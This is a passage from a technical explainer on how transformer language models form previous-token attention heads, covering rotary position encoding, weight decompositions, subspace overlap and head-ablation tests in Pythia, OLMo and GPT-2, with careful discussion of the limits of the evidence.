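They therefore measured these lengths on ten Shakespeare quotations. In most layers, the slow pairs were much longer than the fast ones. The model made noticeable use of the fast pairs mainly in the first and last layers, and heads 5 and 8 stood out in the first layer. Both are positional heads, which attend to a fixed distance regardless of the tokens. A positional head in the last layer, which attends to the current token, also relies mainly on the fast pairs. The lengths only limit how much a pair could contribute, but together with the sharp attention patterns they are convincing evidence that these heads rely on the fast pairs. Barbero and colleagues report consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B.

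The contrast with GPT-2 suggests that the kind of position encoding affects how early a clean previous-token head can form. This evidence is inconclusive because other rotary models have their strongest previous-token heads in later layers.

### One query and one key shared by several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a 67-million-parameter language model in April 2026. It has four layers with six heads each, rotary encoding and MLPs. Its main previous-token head, L1H1, is in the second layer and puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Most other heads in that layer also give the previous token a good deal of attention.

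The decomposition splits the weights of a whole layer at once, so a single piece can extend over several heads. Among the query and key pieces of the second layer, the two with the largest weights are also active most often. The query piece, number 316, matters at 96.7% of tokens, and the key piece, number 329, at 99.8%. Both are strongest in L1H1 but have substantial weights in other heads.

For each head, one can calculate what this pair adds to the attention score at any distance r. If u is the query direction that the first piece writes in that head and w is the key direction that the second writes, the contribution is proportional to

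uᵀ R^(−r) w

where R turns every pair of coordinates by one step, as before. It is large at short distances and weak or negative further back, in L1H1 and in several other heads. Since both pieces are almost always active, the tokens hardly affect whether the rule applies. The pair is what the constant queries and keys of the rotary construction look like when a model learns them from text. Fittschen and colleagues traced that constant to the first MLP in their model. The same could be true here, since L1H1 also comes right after the first MLP, but it would need a separate test.

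When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query piece 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece did not visibly change the average pattern.

That experiment does not isolate attention to the previous token, because piece 316 has a second use. Combined with another key piece, which is active at punctuation, line breaks and some common words, it makes heads attend to the last boundary in the text, often at longer distances. A more selective test subtracted only the contribution of pieces 316 and 329 from the scores. This also destroyed the attention to recent tokens, which is better evidence that the pair is responsible.

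The decomposition misses some of what the model does. When the model runs only on the pieces that the method identifies as important for each input, its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Attention to recent tokens is still unlikely to be an artefact, because the effect is so large.

### Do these heads carry different information?

Several heads that look at the same token could be copying the same information, which would make them backups for each other, or different parts of it. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that their OV circuits read and write. For each head they computed two matrices:

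M_read = W_OVᵀ W_OV and M_write = W_OV W_OVᵀ

The first describes which directions of the stream the head reads and how strongly, and the second does the same for writing. The overlap between heads a and b is the cosine similarity of their matrices:

overlap = ⟨M_a, M_b⟩ / (‖M_a‖ ‖M_b‖)

Here ⟨M_a, M_b⟩ is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries. The overlap is 1 if the heads use the same directions in the same proportions and 0 if their directions are all at right angles. Two random heads with 128 dimensions in a stream of 768 would overlap by about 128 / (768 + 128 + 1), or 0.143, because each occupies a sixth of the space.

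The researchers also gave more weight to directions along which the model's activations vary a lot, because overlap in directions that carry no information is irrelevant. They compared these weighted overlaps with those of random matrices weighted the same way.

The subspaces that the five heads in the previous-token behaviour read from overlap with one another about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, and those they write to overlap about as much or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the heads mostly carry different information, perhaps because one head is too narrow to copy everything about a token.

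Even that may be too strong, because heads can read from different directions and still copy the same fact. A random 128-dimensional projection of a token's embedding is normally enough to tell 50,000 tokens apart, so two heads with no overlap could each pass on the full identity of the previous token. The measurement makes it unlikely that the heads have duplicate weights. To show that their information differs, one would have to train a probe on each head's output and compare what the probes can recover.

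### Removing the heads from billion-parameter models

The small-model account predicts that induction will fail without previous-token heads, however large the model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, May 2026) tested this in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

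A head qualified for removal if the previous token was its main target and received at least 100 times as much attention as a typical other position. In a sequence of 256 tokens, that takes roughly 30% of the head's attention. Eight or nine heads per model met this threshold, but their strength varied widely. L3H5 in Pythia 1B attends to almost nothing except the previous token, while others barely qualify. The strongest previous-token heads in OLMo and OLMoE are L11H10 and L8H10, respectively, both well beyond the early layers.

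The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens. In each sequence, A was followed by B once, and A appeared again at the end. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was B. In the control, Xu removed randomly chosen heads.

| Model | Heads removed | Intact model | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
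| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The result goes in the predicted direction in all three models, but the baselines are very low. The intact models got 81, 20 and 96 of the 2,000 sequences right, which is under 5% but far better than guessing among nearly 10,000 tokens. In OLMo, the whole effect consists of 20 sequences, and removing random heads more than doubled the number of correct answers. The task is probably hard because a single pair appears among random filler, whereas in a long repeated block a model can match several preceding tokens at once.

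The controls raise further doubts. In OLMoE, removing random heads already eliminated most of the correct answers. The control figures for all three models are also identical to those in a separate experiment in which Xu removed only three or four induction heads. They may therefore come from the same runs, with fewer heads removed than in the previous-token test. Results can also vary with which random heads are removed. In a related experiment on Pythia 1B, eight random selections of heads to remove gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.30%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model.

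Pythia 1B still gives the clearest of the three results, because none of the eight removed heads was also in its set of induction heads. In the other two models, the two sets of heads partly overlapped, so the removal could have disabled some induction heads directly. Removing eight heads at once may also harm prediction in general, which a test of induction alone can't detect. A stronger test would use longer repeated sequences, several matched controls and a measure of loss on ordinary text.

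Xu's baseline was closer to usable in a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2, which solved 16.1% of the sequences. Removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, while removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by five to ten points. Other heads can evidently replace a single previous-token head more easily than a single induction head.

Xu found one near-perfect previous-token head in each of three smaller models, and also suggests that each model may have exactly one. Pythia 1B doesn't fit this pattern, because L6H3 also passes the threshold by a factor of more than ten thousand.

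### Whether a head is the right unit

In a two-layer attention-only model, "the previous-token head" often refers to a single component with one job. In larger models, a single head can be too small a unit to explain how the model attends to the previous token. In the four-layer model, several heads share the query and key that produce this attention, and in GPT-2, the information passes through at least six early heads before L4H11 sharpens it.

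A head can also be too large a unit of analysis, because one head can have several functions. L4H11 has one set of query and key pieces for tokens in general and another for names. L1H1 puts about 40% of its attention on tokens other than the previous one, including punctuation and line breaks. Removing either head would remove all of its functions at once.

The head remains the natural unit for attention patterns, because softmax works on each head separately. When the shared query and key raise the previous token's score, the effect depends on the other scores in that head, so the same pair can produce a sharp pattern in one head and a faint one in another.

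Weight pieces are not yet a dependable replacement. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their decomposition twice with different random starting values, and the best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. Cao and colleagues applied the same method to one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, then asked a language model to spot the odd one out among five examples, four of which had activated the same piece. The model succeeded 20% and 22% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. With pieces from Cao and colleagues' own method, it succeeded 62% and 57% of the time, but they haven't reported whether those pieces stay the same from one run to the next.
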